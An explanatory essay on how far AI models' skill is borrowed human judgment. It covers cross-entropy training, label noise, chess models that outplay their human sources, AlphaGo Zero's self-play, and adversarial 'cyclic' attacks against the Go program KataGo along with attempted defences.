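# How much of an AI model's competence is borrowed human judgment, and where it breaks down

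## What borrowed judgment is and how to detect it

Today's widely used AI models learn their behaviour from examples, most of which people made. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, starts from books, web pages and computer code. An image classifier starts from pictures that people have sorted, and some game programs start from records of human play. This leads naturally to the view that the models' skill is reproduced human judgment, so that a model diagnoses well because doctors diagnosed well in the material it learned from.

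Borrowed judgment is competence that a model has because it reproduces judgments people made in its training data, labels or ratings. This competence should not extend beyond those judgments. Competence from another source may, so anyone relying on a model for a problem that nobody has solved would want to know which kind it has.

### How human judgment gets into a model

Most borrowed judgment reaches a model as text. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in enormous amounts of writing, and adjust it to give the actual next token a higher probability. This produces a base model, which developers then usually fine-tune, or train further on a narrower task or behaviour.

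Fine-tuning brings in human judgment more deliberately. Paid writers produce demonstrations, which are good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to predict those too. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that the model then leans towards a small group of mostly non-expert writers and may lose some of what specialists had put into the original text. For narrower jobs, people supply labels, which are short verdicts such as "tumour" or "no tumour". People also rate a model's answers by comparing several and picking the best. Developers use these ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer raters will prefer. They then adjust the first model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens whatever scores well. Tens of thousands of people do this rating work, according to Farrell, Gopnik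 and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*.

Ratings can convey knowledge that demonstrations can't, because people can often recognise a good answer they could not have written. Cunningham calls this tacit knowledge and cites an experiment in which raters preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though the human summarizers may have been working to different criteria from the raters'. A model trained on ratings can write better than its raters, but it cannot learn from a good answer that they fail to recognise as good. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call such ratings "prejudgement" because raters judge an answer without seeing its consequences, like an expert who approves a cake recipe before anyone has baked the cake.

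The alternative is a checker, a procedure that tests an answer without human opinion, such as the rules of a game, a test suite for a piece of software, or a proof assistant, which verifies a formal proof step by step. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics program. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, so people wrote roughly one proof in a thousand. People also wrote the rules the proving system applies, but they did not have to judge each attempt.

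### Why a predictor converges on the human answers

Take a question x, and let p(y|x) be the share of people in the data who answer it with y. The model assigns its own probability q(y|x) to each answer. For every recorded answer, training imposes a penalty of −log q(y|x), which is small when the model gave that answer a high probability. The average penalty on question x is the cross-entropy:

−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

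The sum runs over the possible answers. H(p), the entropy, measures how much people disagree and doesn't depend on the model. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, the penalty is lowest when the model's answers have exactly the human distribution, whether or not the human answers are correct.

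Suppose a doctor reads scans and is right 90% of the time. A model learns from a very large number of this doctor's diagnoses, and a laboratory test later shows what each new patient had.

In one version of the story, one patient in ten has a rare illness that the doctor always mistakes for a common one, and the doctor gets every other diagnosis right. On scans of the rare illness, p assigns all its probability to the wrong diagnosis, so a model that matches p gives the wrong diagnosis too. The model is right 90% of the time, and training it on another million diagnoses from the same doctor will not improve its accuracy.

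In another version the mistakes are lapses, equally likely on any scan. The model then assigns the right name a probability of 0.9 every time. If it draws its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities (sampling at temperature 1), it makes mistakes as often as the doctor did and scores 90%. If it always gives the most probable answer (temperature 0), it scores 100%. Most real doctors will make both kinds of mistake. If half the mistakes are lapses and half come from a fixed misreading, the model can reach 95%.

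Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, tested the favourable case, where errors are random, on images of handwritten digits. When they changed half of the training labels to a random wrong digit, the network's error on new images rose only from 1.01% to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.23%. The network could still learn the right digit because the correct label, at 20%, was more common than any of the nine wrong ones, at about 9% each. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that random errors also average out in a chess model.

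In the eye-disease data that Guan and colleagues later studied, two doctors grading the same photograph agreed 55.4% of the time, and a doctor grading the same photograph twice gave the same grade 70.7% of the time. Doctors' disagreements with their own earlier grades seem to be lapses. The lower agreement between doctors suggests that they also have settled differences of opinion, which averaging removes only where the doctors lean in different directions.

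A model can also beat every one of its sources by learning each subject from the people who know it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents the human distribution as a mixture, p(y|x) = Σ g(i|x) f_i(y|x), where f_i is person i's answers and g(i|x) is that person's share of the data on question x. Imagine a heart specialist who is right about every heart case and half of the skin cases, and a skin specialist with the reverse record. On an even mix of patients, each scores 75%. A model trained on both scores 100% if each writes only about their own field, but its sampled answers score 75% if both write equally about everything. The gain therefore depends on people writing more about what they know, and Cunningham notes that on astrology or conspiracy theories the most talkative people may be the least accurate. In an experiment that met this condition,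 Abreu and colleagues trained a small language model on invented facts from simulated experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the total, and with enough experts the model came close to perfect accuracy.

Combining facts that no single expert holds together was much harder. For example, one expert knows who composed a piece, another knows where that composer was born, and the question is where the composer of the piece was born. A larger model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which terms tend to occur together. The model's score rose to over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. People supply the facts in these answers, but not necessarily the step that joins them.

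### The disease nobody has diagnosed

Training gives each kind of scan a weight based on how often it occurs in the data. A scan unlike any in the data has zero weight, so training doesn't directly constrain what the model does with it. The model's answer depends on how it extends what it learned from other scans, and it might plausibly name whichever familiar disease looks most similar. Farrell and colleagues expect models in general to be most accurate in situations common in their data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. A model's training distribution is the range and frequency of cases it trained on, and a case outside that distribution is off-distribution.

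"Nobody has diagnosed it" can mean different things, though, and they call for different evidence.

Perhaps the doctor worked in Norway and the disease occurs in the Amazon. The data don't include the disease, but a specialist in tropical medicine would recognize it at once. This is an unfamiliar case, meaning an off-distribution case that competent people could still judge well. Because people can supply the right answer, they can also measure how far the model falls short.

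Or suppose the disease is real and distinct, but no doctor can tell it from similar diseases on a scan. Diagnosing it from the scan is then a beyond-human task, one on which people cannot reliably produce or check the right answer. A right answer still exists, and the course of the illness may reveal it years later.

In an unprecedented case, there is no settled human judgment to copy. For example, a new scanner picks up an odd pattern in people who feel well, and the medical profession has not settled whether the pattern is a disease. Waiting for lab results does not help much either, because part of the question is what ought to count as illness. Cases can change category over time. A new blood test can turn a beyond-human task into routine work, and medical practice eventually settles some unprecedented cases.

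### Is human data a ceiling?

Farrell and colleagues give the fullest statement of the view that large models pass on what people already know. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers who never meet, and a language model similarly condenses text, so someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants. On this view, a summary of so many perspectives may contain patterns that no individual has noticed, but the models lack the human capacity to act on a changing world and revise beliefs as evidence comes in. Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, restated this view while acknowledging that AI agents now solve major open mathematical problems.

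In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, distinguishes AI from human judgment more sharply, comparing a model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never touched a body. When 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources, the models often reached similar ratings, but their justifications drew on patterns of wording, while people's drew on facts and experience. The experiment doesn't fully support Quattrociocchi's conclusion, because a written justification does not record how a model or a person arrived at a rating.

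Silver and Sutton accept that imitating humans limits what an agent can achieve. Existing human data doesn't contain new theorems and technologies, they argue, and an agent that copies it also inherits its mistakes. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by spirits. They propose using rewards from the environment instead, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam result. A person can still supply the reward by reporting a consequence (the cake tasted good) rather than a forecast. Silver's new company intends to train with no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, published by its investor Sequoia Capital. Yet in Silver and Sutton's sketch, user feedback determines which signals the agent should pursue. People would no longer judge individual answers, but the choice of goal would still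 depend on their judgment, and an unprecedented case would cause trouble there.

Yudkowsky (2023) replies in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Someone who posts the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves, only had to multiply, but a program predicting that text has to factor the product. Similarly, scientists write a results section after running the experiment, while a model has to predict the results without running it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, use the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars without knowing the laws behind them. To predict his next entry well, a model would need something like those laws. The newsletter AGI Friday (2026), in *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*,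 applies the same idea to a hospital where doctors record the course of a disease they do not understand.

This is consistent with the formula. The best predictor still matches p, but p now describes everything that people write down, and the patient's body determined some of it. A model trained only on the doctor's diagnoses inherits the doctor's blind spots, whereas one trained on full case notes with outcomes can predict those outcomes better if it learns what the doctor misses.

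It may not do so in practice. A critic replying to Yudkowsky's post objected that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what the training penalty favours. Yudkowsky answered that he was disputing only the inference from human text to a human limit, and on that narrower point the argument holds. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the adequacy of present training methods as a separate question, and mention language models that learned planetary orbits without applying Newtonian mechanics. The hospital example also has a real counterpart. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) warns that models trained on millions of health records produce plausible patient timelines, but that without calibration their probabilities may not match reality.

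### Telling borrowed skill from other skill

The obvious test is to compare the model with the best person in its data. The trouble is that pooling alone can win this contest, as the two specialists showed. Cunningham therefore separates several standards: beating the average person, beating the average of everyone's answers, beating the best single person, and beating whichever person is best on each question. Averaging and specialization can meet all but the last. (Weak-to-strong experiments, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, use a related measure called performance gap recovered.)

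A more direct method is to retrain the model without the human data. If the new model learns the skill anyway, human judgment was not necessary for it, although the original model may have relied heavily on that judgment. This test is feasible for a board game, but for a language model it would mean removing the language it learns from.

Researchers can also change the task so that remembered answers no longer fit but the required skill stays the same. If the model's score then falls, that suggests copying, but only if people's scores don't fall similarly on the changed version.

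Shared errors are good evidence of borrowed judgment when they are specific. If a model mistakes a rare illness for a common one, exactly as the doctor it learned from did, it probably got the mistake from the doctor. But Yudkowsky argues that a program that can predict an error need not make that error itself. In Cunningham's example, a model may answer as a person would when asked where Venus will be on a certain date, but draw on a better pattern in the records when asked to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". Getting a model to use knowledge it already has is called elicitation, and poor elicitation can make a model look more like its sources than it is.

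Another clue is whether a checker was available during training. If one was, the skill may come from training against it, even if human examples got the skill started, as with AlphaProof. If not, the skill more likely comes from human judgment, which is often also the only standard for measuring it. In content moderation, Cunningham notes, the correct answer is whatever a majority of raters or a senior employee decides. A model can be more consistent than those people, but a score based on their decisions can't show that it judges better than they do.

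## Chess models that outplay the people they learned from

Chess makes it easy to compare a model with the people it learned from, because regular players have ratings that rise when they win and fall when they lose. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% of the points in their games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reported that the average rating on Lichess, a free chess site that publishes its users' games, was 1525, and that only 5% of players were below 1000.

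Zhang and colleagues trained three language models on Lichess games from 2023, capping the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. Each model had 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a chatbot has, and learned to predict the next character in game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The records included each game's result, but the models were given no rules, view of the board or indication of which moves were good.

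The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, set to three strengths whose Lichess ratings they had estimated. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. With the temperature close to zero, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, although a separate analysis put the 1000 model nearer 1450. A model trained only on games by roughly the weakest twentieth of Lichess players was therefore playing almost as well as the average player. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap, and at temperature 1 none of the three did.

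### How the most common move wins

Suppose k players contribute equally to the data, and f_i(y|x) is the chance that player i chooses move y in position x. Training pushes the model towards their average:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

Let R(f) be the average value of the moves that f chooses across the test positions. The value of an average of players is the average of their values, so

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

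A model that samples at temperature 1 from f̄, the average of its sources' move distributions, can never outperform its best source. It plays like a team that picks a member at random to make each move.

Lowering the temperature τ changes this. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which widens the lead of the most probable move. As τ approaches zero, the model always plays the most common move. Call that way of playing f̄_max. Zhang and colleagues proved that

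R(f̄_max) > max R(f_i)

if and only if there is some temperature between 0 and 1 at which, and below which, the model always beats its best source. (They apply τ to the probabilities slightly differently, but the result at the limit is the same.) The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to match any distribution, and players who all contribute equally in every position. It doesn't guarantee that the most common moves are good. That depends on the players' mistakes.

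Take a position in which 60% of players find the best move and the rest scatter evenly over eight bad ones. Then take another in which 40% find the best move and 60% all make the same mistake. The model finds the best move this often:

| Players' choices | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% best move, 5% on each of eight bad moves | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| 40% best move, 60% on one bad move | 40% | 31% | 0% |

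The vote removes every mistake in the first position, but in the second it removes every correct answer, so the model does worse than a player picked at random.

The best move does not need a majority, just as the correct digit did not when 80% of the labels were wrong, and it need not be any player's favourite. Suppose two players each find the best move 40% of the time, but one otherwise always blunders with the queen and the other with a rook. Averaging their choices gives the best move 40% and each blunder 30%, so the model plays the best move every time. The model adds up how often people choose each move, which differs slightly from counting one vote per person.

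In real games the improvement was concentrated in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate 100 games by the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised its average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40%, but in some positions the gain was over five percentage points. The model's moves matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23%. It still played many inferior moves, but avoiding a few serious blunders can change the result of a game.

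The experiment differs from the theorem because most positions after the opening occur only once in the data, so the model can't count how often players chose each move. It has to pool choices from similar positions, which requires some grasp of the board.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) gives good evidence that a model of nearly the same design tracks the board. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. Karvonen then erased a piece from the model's internal record of the board without changing the text of the game. After the edit, 92% of the model's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 41% without it. The model was evidently using this record to choose moves, not just looking up old games.

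### Mistakes that survive the vote

Maia, a set of chess programs from the University of Toronto and its collaborators, shows more clearly which human mistakes survive. Its developers trained nine versions, each on 12 million games by players within a narrow rating band between 1100 and 1999. Each version predicts the move a player at that level would most probably make in a given position. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues noted in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version plays above the level of its training data. They compared playing the 1100 version to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

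Many mistakes do not cancel out. The same developers describe a position in which the versions trained on players rated below about 1500 predict a tempting but wrong pawn move. Adding more games by 1100-rated players would presumably not help, because the mistake is the popular choice in that position.

CSSLab (2020), the Toronto group behind Maia, reported that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. Nobody could predict these blunders if they were random. Maia plays the move it considers most probable, in effect taking a vote among human players, so it would make every blunder it predicts correctly, which is more than a quarter of them.

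Maia's human habits also persist when another program chooses some of the moves. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired Maia with Leela, a strong program that learned by playing against itself, and chose at random between their suggested moves. This could lead Maia into positions unlike those in its training games. Its suggestions still showed most of the human biases the paper examined, though Maia was no more reluctant than Leela to move pieces backwards.

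A model that copies a human mistake may still have the knowledge to avoid it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a single model that predicts a player's move based partly on the player's rating. They selected positions in which it blunders at low rating settings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. They then retrained only the model's final layer, separately for each concept, to output the best move. On new positions, accuracy at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

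Maia-2 learned from strong players as well as weak ones, so the experiment does not show that strong play can be recovered from weak players' games alone. But a model trained to reproduce a novice's blunder can still represent the threat the novice missed, so when a model repeats a human error, that is weaker evidence that it lacks the relevant information.

### Why the gain stopped at 1500

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of variety in its data. They measured the entropy of players' choices in common positions, those with more than 100 recorded moves, and found it was highest with the cap at 1000 and lowest with the cap at 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, but that the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. If most 1500-rated players overlook the same things, a vote among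 them won't correct for it.

This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Common positions come mostly from the opening and the endgame, so the measurement mostly leaves out the middle of the game. Entropy also doesn't distinguish random errors from a choice between several good moves.

The models' size may have been the real limit, since all three ended up near 1500 whatever their cap. Karvonen's 50-million-parameter model had no cap, and its training games averaged 1690, yet Karvonen judged it weaker than that average. Karvonen (2024) had earlier reported, in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, that one model reached about 1500 after a few more days of training. The rating scales are not identical, but a model of this size may be unable to play much better than that after training on game records. If so, the model capped at 1500 had no room to improve.

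Versions of Maia trained on players of different strengths also perform similarly on puzzles. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, a Lichess blogger gave 20,552 puzzles to the versions trained on players rated around 1100, 1500 and 1900, which earned puzzle ratings of 1336, 1362 and 1363. Shared human errors could explain the small differences, but so could the limits of a small network that picks a move without calculating ahead.

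A model of the same general type can play much better. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a model with 270 million parameters that learned from a chess program's evaluations and reached a rating of 2895 against human players in fast games. It had both a better teacher and more parameters than the 1500 model, so its result doesn't show which of the two limited that model. Training a larger model on the same capped games would test this more directly.

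### Games that begin with random moves

Karvonen also tested the model on unfamiliar positions by starting games with 20 random moves. Competent players could still judge these positions, so the task wasn't beyond human ability. The model's win rate against Stockfish's weakest setting, counting draws as half a win, fell from 69.6% to 16.7%.

Much of this collapse seems to come from the model imitating weak players. Random moves resemble very weak play, and a model that predicts games well will continue such a game with more bad moves. A probe for player skill classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Karvonen then calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity in games by strong and weak players, and added it while the model played. Its win rate on the random boards rose to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the same edit raised the win rate only slightly,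 to 72.3%.

The model had more skill than it was using, and better elicitation recovered about half of the loss. The rest might come from a real inability to handle strange positions or from the limits of a rather crude edit.

### Three ways to exceed every source

Abreu and colleagues place the chess result in a wider taxonomy. They call the averaging of errors "skill denoising", which requires people to answer the same questions and make independent mistakes. In their test, each simulated expert knew a random 20% of a set of invented facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it was about as accurate as a single expert.

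Skill selection means learning each subject from the people who know it, as with the heart and skin specialists. For two experts a and b, the model can beat both only if

E[(r_x(a) − r_x(b)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here r_x is an expert's expected score on question x, g is that expert's share of the data on it, and E is the average over test questions. The better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes more about it. This can work even at temperature 1, and even where most people share a misconception, provided they write little about it. In Abreu and colleagues' simulations, the model became more accurate as the simulated experts kept more closely to what they knew.

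Skill generalization combines facts that no single expert has all of, as in the question about the composer's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model biased toward simple solutions will learn to combine facts once memorizing the combined answers takes more storage than keeping the single facts and a rule for joining them. Their training data contained 80,000 combined answers and about 54,500 single facts, but the model still got only 34% of new combinations right. Training evidently follows this bias only loosely, unless the joining rule takes a lot of storage. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the score to 37%. Writing out the intermediate step helped much more, because each step is then a question that some expert can answer.

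Abreu and colleagues say the taxonomy does not cover what they call skill discovery. Zhang and colleagues also state that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. The chess models capped at 1000 and 1300 outplayed every person in their data, but they depended entirely on those people's pooled choices. If nearly all of those players overlook a strong move, their pooled choices will exclude it, and a program would need some other way to learn the move's value, such as playing games against itself.

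## Go programs with and without human games

DeepMind tested this by building one version of its Go program, AlphaGo, that began with human games and another that began with only the rules. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever holds or surrounds more of the board at the end wins.

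*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes Go programs trained with and without human games. DeepMind trained the original AlphaGo's "policy network" to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by reinforcement learning. Another network, the "value network", learned to predict who would win games that the policy network played against itself. During a match, a search procedure used the policy network to choose which moves to examine and the value network to evaluate the resulting positions. This program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Because AlphaGo had learned from both expert games and self-play, these victories could not show how much of its skill came from the experts.

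AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used no human games. Its network started with random settings, so it began by playing random moves. People still supplied the rules, a network design suited to a square grid, the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing, and the search method, but no information about which moves were good. Earlier programs had all barred a player from filling in the safe spaces inside its own groups, which is usually a blunder, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn to avoid those moves.

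### How the program learned from itself

AlphaGo Zero has a single network. Given a position s, it outputs a probability p for every move and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. Before each move in a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of possible play, and at every step it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

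Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached after that move, P is the network's initial probability for the move, N(s,a) is how many times simulations have tried it, N(s) is the total count for all moves, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high initial probability but that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules determine the winner.

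The program then converts the counts into a new set of probabilities, π. Suppose the network gives one move 60% and another 10%, but the positions after the second move are better. The search might use 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on the second move, and π would then give that move 75%.

The program picks its moves from π until the game ends, and records the result z as 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

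(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term pushes the network's forecast towards the actual result, and the last discourages large parameter values. The middle term is the same cross-entropy penalty that makes a language model reproduce human answers, but with the search's probabilities in place of the human ones. The network still learns by imitation, but it imitates itself with 1,600 simulations of lookahead, which is a stronger player. As the network improves, the search that uses it also improves, giving the network a better player to imitate.

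The rules keep this process from being circular. If the network and the search learned only from each other, they could settle on the same wrong evaluation, but the rules provide a check by giving every game a result that neither can change. In each round, the best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with some random variation so that it plays moves it would otherwise not choose. A new network replaces it only after winning more than 55% of 400 trial games against it.

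### What the human games were worth

After three days of training on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. This network won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games.

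| Program | Human games in training? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) attributes the program's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

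The 100–0 result exaggerates the effect of removing human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on identical data, newer layers added over 600 rating points and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. In a fairer comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict moves from human games on KGS, an online Go server. The human-trained program was stronger at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours of training. Even this comparison favours self-play somewhat, since the KGS games came from amateurs.

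Master learned from both human games and self-play, and it finished only 327 Elo points behind AlphaGo Zero. It also used hand-designed inputs, so the gap doesn't prove that the human games held it back. Their influence may have faded as self-play went on. AlphaGo Zero does establish that a program can reach superhuman strength at Go without any human examples.

### Half the moves still match

The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of moves in a set of professional games. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% after three days of self-play, and a larger version predicted 51.3%. "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of those games. In the main text, the human-trained network is better, but in the table it has the larger error, 0.207 compared with 0.177 for the three-day self-play network.

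*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) tracked this agreement during the training of an open-source program of the same name, which learned by nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero. The program's match with professional moves levelled off at about 46% after roughly 125,000 of 1.5 million training steps, but it kept getting stronger. It took about a million steps to become as strong as an earlier prototype, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. By the end of training, it was winning 60% of its games against that prototype.

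These percentages don't measure human accuracy, because many positions have several good moves, especially early in the game. But they suggest that human experts had already discovered much of how to play well. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. The professional games in the ELF OpenGo test dated from 2011 to 2015, before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, so the players could not have learned their moves from AlphaGo. ELF OpenGo and the professionals agreed because they had learned the same game, so a model's agreement with experts is weak evidence that it borrowed their judgment, at least when the experts are right.

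Go professionals now borrow judgment from the programs. They spend hours a day studying with them, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. It reports that the moves of Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, match AI recommendations 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%.

Self-play programs also learn in a different order from people. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group as it zigzags across the board, and the outcome may depend on a stone far away. Beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero handled them properly only late in training. Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions and found that it never fully mastered them. Quadrupling the search helped, but the program still made mistakes.

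### The ring that KataGo fails to defend

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, turned out to have a much worse weakness than the one with ladders. KataGo also learns by self-play, though its developer, David Wu, gave it some hand-designed inputs, including one that marks stones an opponent could capture in a ladder. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

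The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule that prevented this and trained a second adversary.

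The second adversary found what the researchers call the cyclic attack. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it at once. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. More search helped KataGo only a little. The attack won 82% of 50 games at a million positions per move, and 72% at ten million. Searching ten million positions can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

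The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, and even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

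The attack also works on programs other than KataGo, so KataGo's hand-designed inputs cannot fully explain why it succeeds. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that learned without human games. Those rates are low, but people playing the attack by hand have beaten both programs.

### Repairs that hold only against old attacks

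In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that searched just 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

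Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each time training new adversaries against the improved program.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, December 2023 KataGo | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version, against a non-cyclic "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More practice positions, May 2024 KataGo | 65,536 | 56% |
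| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly when the rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. The attack became less effective when KataGo searched more.

In the nine-round defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo soon won over 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against, given a moderate amount of search. The final adversary still won 42% of games against the final KataGo, using a ring with a smaller group inside it. A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, was trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 positions searched per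 move but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made some attacks harder.

Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large groups. For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The program learned only from its own games and reached roughly the level of the best human players. It still lost to cyclic attacks, so convolutional networks are not the only cause of the weakness.

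There is less evidence about current versions. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, one of the four professionals who had lost to the ELF OpenGo prototype, beat KataGo 2–1. Shin received two free stones in each game, worth a lead of 18.5 points at the start of the deciding game, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours plus extra time. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and protecting territory. Because this was ordinary good play with a head start, it provides little evidence about whether the cyclic attack still works.

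A month later Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the programs nine stones. 三言财经 reported the remark in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke's claim closely resembles Pelrine's experience and suggests the weakness persists, but without a count of games against a named version, it can't show how common the failures are.

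### Why self-play leaves gaps

A cyclic attack is an unfamiliar case for KataGo, though Tseng and colleagues note that novices can easily learn to defend against it. In self-play, both sides have the same strengths and blind spots, and neither is likely to try a strategy that would lose to a sensible reply. The program can therefore play millions of games without learning to respond to that strategy. For this reason, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the vulnerability, though they don't rule out a more general problem with neural networks.

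The programs in the nine-round experiment practised against many cyclic attacks and still lost to new variations, so missing examples cannot fully explain the losses. People see these variations as the same threat, but the networks seem to have learned particular shapes instead of the general idea.

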